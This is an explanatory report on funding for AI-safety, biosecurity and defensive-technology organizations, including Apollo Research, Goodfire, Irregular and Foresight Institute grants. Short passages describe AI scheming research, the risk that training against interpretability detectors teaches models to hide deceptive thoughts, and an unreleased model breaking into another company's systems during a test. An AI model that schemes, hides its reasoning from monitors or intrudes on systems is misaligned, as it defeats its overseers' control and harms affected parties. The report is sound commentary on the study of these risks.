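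- Disseqt AI raised $8 million, according to Blake (2026), in *Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control*.
- Asymptote Labs raised $5.5 million. It gives away the code of its tool for logging agents' activity, and came to the notice of a Wall Street trading firm that was trying the tool out, according to AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026).

Asymptote's case suggests that a company can be both open and profitable when its free tool leads customers to a paid one. Blake puts investment in AI governance companies at about $410 million across 15 deals between September 2 and November 10. But customers may be buying these companies' products for reasons other than safety. One customer of LogicGate, another company in this market, cut the time it spent on assessments by 75 percent and saved 1,200 hours a year, which is a good reason to buy the software even if it doesn't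 prevent accidents.

### Closing the gap

Governments could close most of the gap by buying the protection. A country that would suffer a fifth of the pandemic's damage gains $400 million a year from the early-warning system, and would still come out well ahead if it paid the full $134 million alone. A country that would suffer half a percent of the damage gains only $10 million, so it would have to share the cost or wait for a larger country to act.

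The large country could also hire its own staff and run the system for $20 million. The other $114 million compensates investors for the many companies they back that fail. A government should pay this extra amount only if competition among companies is likely to produce a much better system than its own agency would.

Insurance and liability rules work better for AI agents than for pandemics. An insurer that covers a firm against its agents' mistakes could take $30,000 off the premium if the firm installs a $50,000 monitor. The startup AIUC already sells certification and insurance for AI agents, according to F4 Fund's *Seven Stars Ventures portfolio*. In the pandemic example, insurers who covered $100 billion of losses would save an average of $20 million a year. That is just enough to run the early-warning system, but only a seventh of what the venture fund needs.

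Liability gives a company a reason to protect other people by making it pay for the harm it causes. This incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A firm worth $5 billion that contributed to a $10 trillion pandemic could pay for at most 0.05 percent of the damage. Nobody is liable for a pandemic that starts naturally, such as one caused by a virus from a bat.

Regulators can instead require the protection. Mawby and Landes argue that "if companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety", since a rule is easier to pass when a product that satisfies it already exists. Rules can also create demand for products. Blake connects Disseqt's fundraising to the first enforcement deadlines of the European Union's AI Act.

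In an advance commitment, buyers promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. Suppose a vaccine for a future outbreak would cost $100 million to develop and has a one-in-five chance of working. To break even on average, a company would need to receive at least $500 million if the vaccine worked, and no ordinary customer will pay that before the outbreak. Governments could promise that amount and would owe nothing if the vaccine failed. They would have to write the standard well, because the company would build whatever met it.

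Combining grants with equity lets donors pay for only the part that investors won't fund. If a sensor company earned its $134 million from factories and hospitals, a donor could add a public warning network by covering the network's $20 million running cost. PopVax has a similar mix, with grants for its open vaccine and an equity investment in the company. This approach works best when the private and public products share the expensive research. A warning network that needed entirely different technology would gain little from the company's profitable product.

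Hobbhahn has proposed a more flexible version, in which a funder would pay a team to explore an idea for six months. The money would then become equity if the team started a company, or a donation if it started a nonprofit. He named EF's def/acc program as coming close. This arrangement lets the team learn whether anyone will pay for its work before it chooses a legal form.

### Irregular and Apollo Research

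Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests what hackers could do with AI models. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and reported revenue in the millions. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that it also has government clients. The tasks it tests range from getting past antivirus software to carrying out whole attacks without human help.

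The public sees some of Irregular's results. OpenAI has cited the company's work in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, an investor's account, reports that the UK government and Anthropic use Irregular's scoring framework, SOLVE. The detailed tests remain secret, which may protect the public as well as the company, because a collection of working attacks would help criminals.

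Irregular still works on the same subject as it did under its previous name, but growth could change that. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so investors who put in $80 million must expect either that those few will spend heavily or that Irregular will find a much wider market.

Apollo Research has already begun that search. It studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would change from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its charter. It explained that demand for its tests was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and SAIF. Apollo did not announce the amount.

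Four months later, Apollo Research's priorities had shifted. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations of current models second, behind research into how scheming might arise in future ones. Apollo says its reason is scientific, because a test of today's model can't show what the next generation will do. A separate team is building Watcher, a product that lets security staff set limits on coding agents, block bad actions as they happen and review records of past ones.

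Watcher puts Apollo in the same market as Dante and Vero. It could still serve Apollo's original purpose if the company learns how to catch deception by catching ordinary mistakes, as Hobbhahn expects. A monitor that got better at finding scheming in tests because of what Apollo learned from customers would be a sign of this, but a long list of customers would not.

Apollo took two precautions against drifting from its mission. It gave one of its three board seats to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. It plans to add a second such seat when the board grows to six. The first mission director, the well-known AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, can warn the public or resign, but the other two directors can outvote him in a simple majority vote. Apollo also had an outside firm value the research it had developed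 as a nonprofit, and paid the nonprofit that amount so that investors would not get donor-funded work for free.

Donors still fund some of Apollo's research and governance work. The AI Safety Fund supported its work on monitors that assess an agent without access to its internal workings. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared just over $5 million, an average of less than $500,000 each. The companies selling agent monitors raised much more than that in a single round.

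Apollo intends to publish research papers and reports on what it learns from large deployments. Its evaluations also appear in the system cards of several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Apollo kept working on evaluation after the change. In autumn 2026 it published principles for evaluators who work inside AI companies, and Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

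### Goodfire and the pull toward better models

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* described Ember, a platform for examining and editing models, and named Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners.

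Goodfire has produced useful science. It found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on biological data, and it halved one language model's false statements by using interpretability during training. The company is now putting more effort into training and is looking for a few partners who want custom models.

That is a move toward a general-purpose product. An investor who bought in at $1.25 billion and wants to triple the money needs Goodfire to be worth $3.75 billion, or more if later share sales dilute the stake. Safety inspections alone might never justify that valuation, but everyone who trains an AI model might pay for a better way to do it.

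The move may also weaken interpretability as a safety check. If a developer uses a detector to find deceptive thoughts inside a model and trains the model to have fewer of them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the tool can't detect. Safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", and *Goodfire and training on interpretability* asks whether Goodfire is using it. A commenter replied that Goodfire's method differs because it breaks the training signal into meaningful parts and chooses which ones to apply, but wasn't sure the difference was enough. Goodfire says it knows the risks and is managing them.

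Outsiders could judge this better if Goodfire published all its research. *Don't Fight Backprop*, Web Directions' outline of an interview with two of the company's leaders, mentions "selective research publication" as part of how Goodfire balances growth with its public mission.

### Valthos and Red Queen Bio

Valthos is the real company closest to the early-warning system in the example. GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025) describes it as a nine-person New York startup that combines data from air, sewage and government monitoring to detect threats and speed up the design of countermeasures. Valthos raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI, Lux Capital and Founders Fund.

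The investment in Valthos shows that venture capitalists will fund some early warning, and that they like it combined with products that companies might buy. Valthos works with governments and life sciences organizations, according to Built In NYC's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025), and these customers might pay for protection that everyone shares. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* reports that it is also developing software to analyze biological sequences and update medicines, which drug companies could have their own reasons to buy. If drug companies are better customers than health agencies, early warning could become the smaller part of the business. Valthos does not appear to have promised free alerts to the public.

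Red Queen Bio plans to map the biological threats that AI could make possible and to build medical countermeasures before anyone exploits those threats. It spun out of the biotechnology firm HelixNano and, like Apollo, is a public benefit corporation. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised it, reports a $15 million seed round with OpenAI as lead investor. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* also lists Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures as investors.

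There are no patients to buy a countermeasure to an attack that hasn't happened. OpenAI has a private reason to pay for one, because a terrorist who made a weapon with its model would do the company enormous damage. It therefore receives an unusually large share of the benefit for a single buyer, which may be enough to get the work started. Its interests don't match the public's exactly, since it has less to gain from defenses against natural outbreaks.

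Red Queen Bio commits to open collaboration, which is a looser promise than the open designs Buterin's funds ask for. Full openness would be unwise here because a published map of new biological threats could be very dangerous. Neither Red Queen Bio nor Valthos seems to have changed direction yet, though both are young.

### Incubators and funds for safety companies

Several organizations now back companies because of the risks they might reduce. Seldon Lab in San Francisco has the format closest to that of EF's program. It runs a for-profit accelerator for AI security, and *Request For Startups, AI Security* offers up to $500,000 per startup. Its first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, the sponsor of EF's hackathon. Seldon Labs, the company behind the accelerator, reports that these teams together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic.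 Seldon Lab says six teams presented at the second demo day in April 2026, on subjects including automated cyber defense for critical infrastructure.

Co-founder Esben Kran, when asked what difference the first batch had made, credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6 percent of the total. He also claimed credit for Workshop Labs' successful funding round and for blocking an investor who might have ruined one company's mission. These claims are more specific than anything EF has published, but Kran has more reason than anyone to make them. Seldon listed drift away from safety problems among its most likely failures.

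Accelerators can also push a team to become a company. Luthien, which works on controlling AI systems, converted from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation because the accelerator Seldon requires a for-profit structure. Luthien had also found grants too slow for a market in which companies were quickly adopting coding agents. Hobbhahn's proposal would let such a team test demand before becoming a company.

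Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit, lets founders choose whether to start a nonprofit or a for-profit company. It supported eleven organizations in London in its winter 2024–25 program, and its later program page gives a total of about 15, most of which had raised six- or seven-figure sums. Before the pilot, Manifund's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* set a target that at least 30 percent of the organizations, or four of the eleven, would each raise over $1 million within a year. The published range doesn't show whether they met the target, since six figures can mean $100,000. Catalyze also keeps separate networks of donors and investors, and its *AI safety seed funding network* suggests $50,000 to $300,000 to launch a nonprofit.

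Halcyon Futures combines grants with a venture fund. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says it has helped launch more than 20 organizations and helped them raise over $300 million, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. Most of that money came from sources other than Halcyon. The venture portfolio includes at least 13 companies, according to Granted AI. Halcyon began as a nonprofit and added the fund later, as The Delphi Podcast explains, so it can give a grant where an investment would make no sense.

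Juniper Ventures invests only in "AI assurance", meaning technology that makes AI secure and trustworthy. It launched its first fund in 2024. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, has committed $2.5 million to the second. That fund's first three investments were Apollo, Workshop Labs and Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* includes energy, hardware and computing in this broad category, alongside audits and evaluations. A company that supplies cheaper energy to data centers could speed up AI more than it secures it.

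Lionheart Ventures is only partly a safety fund, so counting its whole portfolio as defensive technology would overstate how much defensive work it funds. St Anne's College, Oxford's *Lionheart Ventures* describes a firm that invests in AI and mental health technology and aims for attractive returns. One of its partners works on existential risk from AI and volunteers as the Foresight Institute's treasurer, according to the institute's *Brandon Goldman*.

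Adding up the other portfolios would also exaggerate the total, because they overlap. Seldon and Juniper both backed Workshop Labs. Juniper also invested in Goodfire, and 50Y (Fifty Years) invested in Apollo and Red Queen Bio. Mawby and Landes think companies are safer than nonprofits because many other investors remain if one loses interest. That is true of investors in general, but those who share a founder's concern about catastrophe are a small, connected group.

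Some of these funders openly struggle with work that nobody will buy. Manifund helped organize Surplus, a three-month program in 2026 for startups that create public goods. Its organizers said they might give a grant to founders committed to running a nonprofit, but would try to talk them out of it. One reader pointed out that about half of the organizers' own examples were nonprofits or close to it, and asked how such projects could make money. Metaplanet, an investment firm founded by Jaan Tallinn, makes grants to projects that don't fit the venture model, according to *AI safety and entrepreneurship*.

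### What companies have supplied

Companies have supplied plenty of protection for other companies. A firm that wants to control its AI agents can choose among many products, some of them free.

Published test results are the closest these companies have come to supplying a public good. AI developers cooperate with Irregular and Apollo partly because they want to show customers and governments that a model is safe to release. Once the results are in a system card, a rival or a regulator can read them for free. But the developer controls what the testers can examine. Apollo's call for evaluators with deep and lasting access inside AI companies implies that the current arrangement isn't enough.

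In biosecurity, investors have paid for teams and early software. Neither Valthos nor Red Queen Bio has yet shown that it can detect or stop an outbreak, and a warning system open to every country still lacks a paying customer. Clean air in schools also lacks paying customers, and has so far relied on donors such as Buterin and public programs such as BREATHE.

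## Foresight Institute's grants and its Existential Hope program

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, gives grants for work that has no paying customer and may be too speculative for a government agency. In 2026 it planned to award about $3 million, along with desks and computing power at two shared offices called AI Nodes. It also runs Existential Hope, a program that encourages people to imagine good futures in enough detail to work toward them. Foresight has backed well-known researchers in security, neuroscience and AI safety, but it is hard to connect many published results to its funding.

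### From nanotechnology to AI safety

Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* paired nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, with AI, which would design them. *III. AI-first science*, part of the institute's latest call for proposals, says that the AI has arrived and the nanotechnology is still catching up.

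Allison Duettmann, the Foresight Institute's chief executive, has held yearly workshops on AI strategy since 2017. From 2020 she turned them toward security and cryptography, where Foresight already had many contacts. In August 2023 Foresight announced grants of $1 million to $1.2 million a year for three approaches to AI safety that it considered underexplored. The grants predate Buterin's essay on d/acc by three months, but both draw on the older idea of differential technology development, and Foresight invited applicants to consider each area in those terms.

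One of Foresight's grant areas was security, which included protecting AI systems from attackers and using cryptography to help rival developers coordinate. Another was cooperation in a world with many capable AI systems, some of which might deceive people or collude with each other. Applicants could study this with game theory or simulations.

The other area was neurotechnology, particularly whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software that behaves as the brain would. Foresight reasons that developers may soon build an AI that matches or exceeds people but doesn't share their values. Software copied from a human brain might share those values because it would think like a person. If researchers could speed up emulation enough, people would have a capable and friendly software intelligence when they needed one. A full copy may take too long, so Foresight also funds "lo-fi"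 emulation, in which a model learns to imitate an animal from recordings of its behavior or brain activity. One early suggestion was to film a laboratory mouse throughout its life and train a model on the video.

This argument doesn't show that a "human-like" system would be safe. Many people abuse power, and a software person might have more power than anyone alive, since its owner could run thousands of copies. A lo-fi model might also imitate a person well in familiar situations but behave differently in new ones. Foresight did ask for proposals on why the area might be a poor choice, which is a good use of a small grant.

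The program's named funders are Protocol Labs, which develops decentralized web technology, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Other donors remain private. Foresight's board has ties to both funders and grantees. Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital sits on the board, as does Dean Tribble of the software company Agoric. Mark Miller, also of Agoric, is a past grantee. Foresight requires successful applicants to disclose their connections to it.

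### How the calls changed

In the first months of its grant program, the Foresight Institute gave ten projects a total of $440,000. It wanted to support twelve more but couldn't afford them, and it thought the ten it did fund could have made good use of $2.4 million. While asking for more donations, it warned that the projects might turn out worse than expected, and that even successful projects would achieve little if the chosen areas didn't matter for AI safety.

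In November 2024, the Foresight Institute added a fourth funding area, tools that automate research and forecasting, in *New Funding Category Open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants*. By the time it published its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), its yearly grant budget had roughly tripled and some grants exceeded $300,000. The guidelines excluded general research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because many funders already concentrated on it. The institute also replaced its broad themes with twelve kinds of project, such as AI mediators for difficult negotiations and software that can prove a critical system free of certain flaws.

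In autumn 2025, Foresight Institute warned applicants to its *Secure AI Grant* that the program was changing and that it would fund only a few exceptional projects that quarter. The Nodes followed in November.

| Call | Areas | Planned yearly total | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Security, cooperation among AIs, neurotechnology | $1–1.2 million | $44,000 on average for the first ten |
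| November 2024 | The same, plus automated research and forecasting | $1.5–2 million | Not stated |
| May 2025 | The same four | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| Spring 2026 | Seven, including longevity and nanotechnology | About $3 million | $10,000–$100,000 |
| October 2026 | Seven, in three parts | Not stated | Typically $30,000–$100,000 |

The 2026 budget was smaller than 2025's and covered more areas. An even split would have given each area $1.25 million in 2025 and about $430,000 in 2026. The Nodes' offices and computers, which also have some value to grantees, may account for part of the difference.

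### The Nodes

Foresight Institute opened its San Francisco and Berlin Nodes on April 1, 2026. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes three kinds of support: grants, office space and access to private computing clusters. When it launched the Nodes, Foresight also let people apply for free space or computing power without a grant.

Foresight set up a third hub, in Cape Town, with the Cape Institute for Safe AI, and calls it a community "xNode". It hopes that other groups will start their own, and offers suitable teams some seed money and advice on computers. The hubs could share computing power and staff while each kept its own management. This is a fairly direct attempt to decentralize research funding, though for now Foresight runs two of the three hubs and decides who gets the grants.

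Applicants who want to work at a hub in person have a strong advantage. Under the spring 2026 terms, Foresight accepted funding-only applicants in "exceptional cases" only. Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node, explains why in *Today is a big day for Foresight*. He thinks people come to a shared office because they are stuck on something hard and want to be near others who understand it. He also thinks they learn far more from overheard conversations and other people's whiteboards than from video calls.

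His account of the first two months, *A Node Manager's Diary*, describes daily life there. Residents met once a week to work, eat together and explain their projects. Two researchers from Ocean Protocol, a decentralized data project, dropped in unplanned, and over lunch they discussed whether to bring a brain-imaging device to a workshop in July. The group AI Safety Berlin was about to have nine desks next door. One member ran a 12-hour workshop on building AI agents for research. The diary is better evidence that people used the space than that the space improved their work, because Royes was writing about his own project and two months is too short to produce research.

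The preference for working in person means that someone in Nairobi with a better idea and a family could lose out to someone who can easily spend a month in Berlin. It also ties a program meant to spread power more widely to two cities that already have plenty of AI researchers.

### The October 2026 call

Foresight's latest call closed on October 31, 2026. Reviews take about three months, so most applicants will probably wait until early 2027 for an answer.

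The first part covers local compute, meaning AI hardware that individuals or communities own. According to Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute*, five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from them may expose private data, pay more as demand rises or lose access. Freely available AI models are now good enough for serious research, so Foresight sees hardware as the remaining need. It wants a cluster that an ordinary person can set up at home, and a plan for selling such clusters widely.

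Whether ownership saves money depends on how much people use the machine. Suppose it costs $30,000 and lasts three years, and a similar one rents for $3 an hour. Ignoring electricity, the owner breaks even after 10,000 hours of use, or 38 percent of the three years. A researcher who used it for 2,000 hours a year would spend less by renting. A Node that ran it day and night would break even in about 14 months. Foresight suggests that home users sell idle time.

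Local compute also makes misuse harder to stop. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but it can't cut off someone who runs the model on their own computer. Foresight concedes that open software and hardware carry some danger, and weighs this against the danger of a few companies or a government deciding who may use AI. People mainly worried about engineered pandemics may reasonably weigh those dangers differently.

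The second part of Foresight Institute's call, *II. Coordination and accountability*, has three areas. In the area on cooperation, Foresight is interested in AI researcher Andrew Critch's idea that agents can coordinate by respecting each other's boundaries. Two neighbors who disagree about what makes a good garden can still agree on where the fence goes. Similarly, AI agents with different goals might agree to stay out of each other's data and property, and each would have a protected position to fall back on if cooperation failed. These boundaries are hard to define, because an agent that floods a shared network with requests may harm everyone without entering anyone's property.

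The area on human empowerment covers when people should keep control of a decision. Foresight gives three cases: when human control improves the result, when people have a right to decide even if they decide less well, and when they couldn't take control back later. It also wants ways to detect hollow oversight, in which a person formally approves an AI's decisions but can't really reject them.

The area on AI insurance and open governance responds to events in the summer of 2026. An unreleased model broke into another company's systems during a test, and nobody was legally required to report it. The US Department of Commerce placed export controls on two models with little notice, and researchers lost access overnight. Foresight wants insurers and independent assessors to provide a middle option between company self-policing and abrupt government intervention.

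A company can't pay for more harm than it is worth, so one proposal is to make developers liable for near-misses as well. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. If there are 200 near-misses for every disaster, the company would have one every five years on average. Charging it $4.75 billion for each would add $950 million a year to its expected costs, which would then equal the expected harm. A court would need to know how close each event came to disaster, and companies would have a strong reason to hide near-misses, so the call also seeks better ways to report and investigate incidents.

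The third part, AI-first science, covers automated nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation, and longevity projects. The longevity projects include replacing old tissue with young tissue and preserving organs or whole people so that doctors can revive them later (biostasis).

Foresight judges proposals by their fit with one of these areas, their effect on existential risk from AI, whether they can make progress within one to three years, and the team's ability. It favors risky projects with large possible benefits, and teams that use AI for work they would otherwise hire people to do. Staff screen the applications and send the strongest to technical advisers. If applicants agree, Foresight may also pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons, which could add money.

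Grantees must make their code, data and other results open source. In the spring 2026 version of *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, Foresight only preferred this and allowed exceptions for specific reasons. The new rule is stricter on paper than the "maximal viable" openness that Buterin asks for, and it fits some areas badly. For example, insurers need confidential information to judge an AI company's security, and Foresight asks for ways to share such information without leaking it. A team working on this could publish its method, but publishing its data would leak the information it was trying to protect. Openness is also a problem for tools that find software flaws, since attackers can use them too.

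### What became of the grants

The clearest published result is a survey of brain emulation that Foresight funded. Two of its five authors, Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman, are Foresight grantees. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review the science and hardware and describe what remains difficult. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting related fields. In such a small field, a few grants could have a noticeable effect. But the survey leaves out ethical and social questions, and it can't show that emulated people would be safer than other forms of AI.

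Foresight Institute's *Security Technologies for Securing AI Systems* gives grantees' own descriptions of their plans. One project, which appears to be Florian Tramèr's at ETH Zurich, concerned threat models, which are precise statements of what an attacker knows and can do. For example, a hidden watermark in AI-generated text might survive an attacker who changes a few words but not one who can test each change against the detector. The researchers expected to find new attacks on existing schemes whose designers had not thought through what attackers could do. Finding such attacks would be useful even without a new defense, because companies could stop relying on the broken schemes.

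A second security team planned to measure how well AI models can hack by giving them "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden token. Irregular has $80 million from investors and does similar testing, so at least some of this work no longer depends on small grants.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, received a grant to support its work with the UK AI Safety Institute. The two had signed an agreement to install systems that would help researchers work across AI companies and government. Having a government partner is a stronger sign of usefulness than most research papers, but it doesn't show how much the grant mattered. The partnership already existed when OpenMined described the project, and a confidentiality agreement limits what outsiders can learn about it.

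Foresight's record on cooperative AI is thinner. It paid for a small workshop on boundaries, the idea that now features in its call. Aurélien Nicolas, a Berlin grantee who runs the company Inversed, is working on cryptographic identities for AI agents. An agent could sign its messages so that recipients could check where they came from and hold the right person responsible. Royes describes a discussion of trustworthy agents that Nicolas led at the Berlin Node in May 2026, an early step toward a working system.

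Dean Thomas, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, wants researchers to be able to send a digital design to an automated laboratory and get back a reliable, standardized experiment. After he received a small grant, Renaissance Philanthropy, one of PopVax's funders, chose him for a program that helps scientists plan large projects, according to Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. The grant may have helped him get chosen, but his Foresight Fellowship, a separate one-year program for early-career researchers, may have helped as much. The same newsletter reports fellows' papers on hydrogen sensors and on energy flow in living cells, neither of which has much to do with AI safety.

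Many grantees already belonged to the established AI safety field. Of the 30 past grantees listed with the October call, at least five come from organizations in that field: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MATS, PIBBSS and the Security Level 5 Task Force. Including university researchers known for work on AI safety or security, such as Fazl Barez at Oxford, brings the share to roughly a third, though people could draw that line differently. FAR.AI also makes grants itself, using $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking*.

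Foresight's list also includes leading scientists outside the field, such as the neuroscientist Ed Boyden and the computer security researcher Dawn Song. Their presence suggests that good researchers take the program seriously. But a laboratory with several large funders might have done the same work without Foresight's grant, while an independent researcher could be unable to continue without $40,000. Foresight requires regular progress reports from all grantees, so it has better evidence than outsiders do about how much difference its grants make.

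### Whether small grants spread the money too thinly

At $30,000 to $100,000 each, $3 million pays for 30 to 100 grants a year. Even the largest grant would probably not cover the cost of employing one experienced engineer in San Francisco for a year. In the first round, Foresight's $440,000 covered only 18 percent of what it thought the ten projects could use, and it often gave applicants the lowest amount they had asked for.

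Small grants are easiest to defend as cheap tests. If a funder splits $400,000 evenly among eight teams, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding something important, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. If the funder split the money between two teams instead, each would need a 34 percent chance to match that. Quadrupling a team's grant would therefore have to more than triple its chance of success, which is plausible for work that needs expensive equipment but unlikely for mathematical work that needs only a laptop.

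The calculation also depends on someone paying to develop what the small grants produce. Passing strong applications to a second funder could help, and the Nodes could too if investors and larger donors visit them often enough.

Foresight expects AI to make small budgets go further. This is reasonable for software, since agents can already do much of the programming that a grantee would once have hired people to do. But agents can't grow tissue or build an electron microscope, so the case for small grants is weakest in the three science areas, unless the teams stick to design and simulation or already have a laboratory.

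### Nanotechnology and longevity as defense

Foresight's program to reduce risks from AI also funds work on frozen organs. Its reasons for funding differ by field, and some relate more closely to defense than others.

Brain emulation has the most direct connection to defensive technology, because Foresight sees it as a safer alternative to other advanced AI. In its spring 2026 call, Foresight valued brain research specifically for its potential to improve "humanity's defensive position". The main difficulty is time. Foresight wants meaningful progress within three years because it expects very capable AI soon, and a field with fewer than 500 dedicated people is unlikely to copy a human brain by then. Cheaper brain mapping is a more realistic goal, and would be useful for medicine whatever happens with AI.

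Foresight supports nanotechnology mainly because it considers the field neglected and promising. It argues that the work crosses too many disciplines for a university department and is too early for venture investors, and that machines that build with atomic precision could make almost everything cheaper. In its funding call, Foresight welcomes defensive uses and safety plans, but it mostly describes general manufacturing technology, which could produce weapons as well as medicines. A funder applying Buterin's test strictly would want the safety work to come first.

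Foresight hardly mentions defense in its case for longevity. It hopes that advanced AI will eventually make aging much easier to treat, and wants to help people who are alive now survive until then. Although Buterin also includes longevity in d/acc, under the goal of helping people thrive, not all of Foresight's budget should count as spending on defensive technology.

Foresight's terms have been inconsistent on this point. In spring 2026 it exempted longevity and nanotechnology from its AI safety criteria and reserved larger grants for areas closer to AI safety. The October criteria mention no exemption, so a team preserving organs would apparently have to explain how its work reduces existential risk from AI. Yet longevity and nanotechnology are now among the areas that get larger grants, while human empowerment and AI insurance get smaller ones. Legal and policy research may simply cost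 less than laboratory work, but the new grant sizes still favor the projects that are hardest to justify as defense.

### Existential Hope

An existential risk threatens to kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Existential hope is the opposite possibility, that the future turns out extremely well. *Existential Hope Day*, an event held alongside an effective altruism conference in the Bay Area, was announced with the question of what people could do to reach a really good outcome "rather than just survival". The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, spoke at the event. He and Duettmann had also given the program's opening talks.

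Duettmann founded the program's website, and Beatrice Erkers now directs the program. She and her colleagues think public discussion dwells on threats and gives people little to aim for. To counter this, they run a podcast, award seven fellowships a year and offer a $10,000 prize for the best new internet meme about a positive and scientifically grounded future, among other activities. In February 2024 they held a two-day hackathon with the Future of Life Institute to design institutions for a world with very powerful AI, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Workshops Reports*.

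Foresight's main conferences, called Vision Weekends, are similar in spirit but broader. The institute planned three for its fortieth anniversary in 2026, in Puerto Rico, London and the Bay Area. The December 2025 meeting combined talks on longevity, security and space with technology demonstrations and a $10,000 contest for project pitches.

In 2025 the program released a free online worldbuilding course, in which students describe a plausible world in 2035 and then work backward to the steps that could lead there. The program's staff announced the course on the Effective Altruism Forum in *elteerkers's Quick Takes*, where they said it probably offered few new concepts to readers who already knew the arguments about AI risk. They wanted to reach newcomers, especially people without technical jobs.

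The program's most detailed work on d/acc is *AI Pathways* (2025), a pair of scenarios by Erkers and Linda Petrini. In one, companies develop powerful "Tool AI" that assists people and rarely acts on its own, aiming to get much of the benefit of more general AI with less danger. In the other, communities follow d/acc and build their own energy systems, food supplies and scientific institutions, which keep working when larger systems fail. Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the scenarios after several rounds of comments. They also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to turn some of the scenarios' milestones into questions for its users to forecast, and offered $5,000 to the eight best commenters.

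One reader on the forum thought the batteries in the d/acc scenario were far too expensive to power a community for days, and that growing food in containers under artificial light wasted energy. He agreed with the part of the scenario in which a local battery earns money by steadying the main grid and supplies its neighborhood only when the grid fails. Like the solar panels Buterin described, this battery combines protection with ordinary use, and it is the part of the scenario most likely to attract investors.

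The same reader questioned how many people want Tool AI. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred it, at least for the near term. But in the reader's own forum survey, only 1 of 39 respondents had voted to ban AI agents. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary stage that would give society time to prepare, and that they might have answered differently if asked about a permanent ban.

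The experts who helped with the d/acc scenario were also unlikely to doubt its premise. They included Buterin, Owocki of Gitcoin, Sankaran of PopVax and Molly Mackinlay of Protocol Labs, one of Foresight's funders. Their experience probably made the scenario more practical, but they were already building or funding d/acc projects, so their involvement isn't evidence that the scenario persuaded anyone to start.

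Evidence of a wider effect is scarce. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* lists more than 17,000 newsletter subscribers, some of whom may have changed their plans because of it. The fellows are easier to follow, but Foresight chooses scientists and entrepreneurs who are already working toward the futures it favors, so it is hard to tell how much the program influenced them. The Future of Life Institute, which helped run the hackathon and interviewed Erkers about the scenarios on its podcast, has nevertheless recommended a $485,000 grant to expand the program, according to its *Foresight Institute* (2026). This is slightly more than Foresight gave to its first ten AI safety projects combined.

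## Zuzalu, Edge City and the Devcon gathering as meeting places for builders

Zuzalu was Buterin's two-month gathering of about 200 people at a resort in Montenegro. Within 18 months, other groups had organized about 20 similar pop-up cities. Edge City, run by two people from the Zuzalu circle, has held some of the largest. Buterin thinks such communities are good places to test defensive technology, because many defensive tools work only when a whole group uses them. The best example so far is Zupass, a privacy tool that people tested at Zuzalu and later used at Devcon. These events do not seem to have produced any trials of technology against airborne disease.

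### Two months in Montenegro

By late 2022 Buterin had read a lot of theory about online communities that might one day found their own towns, and he wanted to try the idea in practice. He chose a size and length between those of a conference, which brings thousands of people together for a few days, and a "hacker house", where ten or twenty programmers live together for months. Four people began work on Zuzalu in January 2023, the team grew to about eight, and the first guests arrived on March 25.

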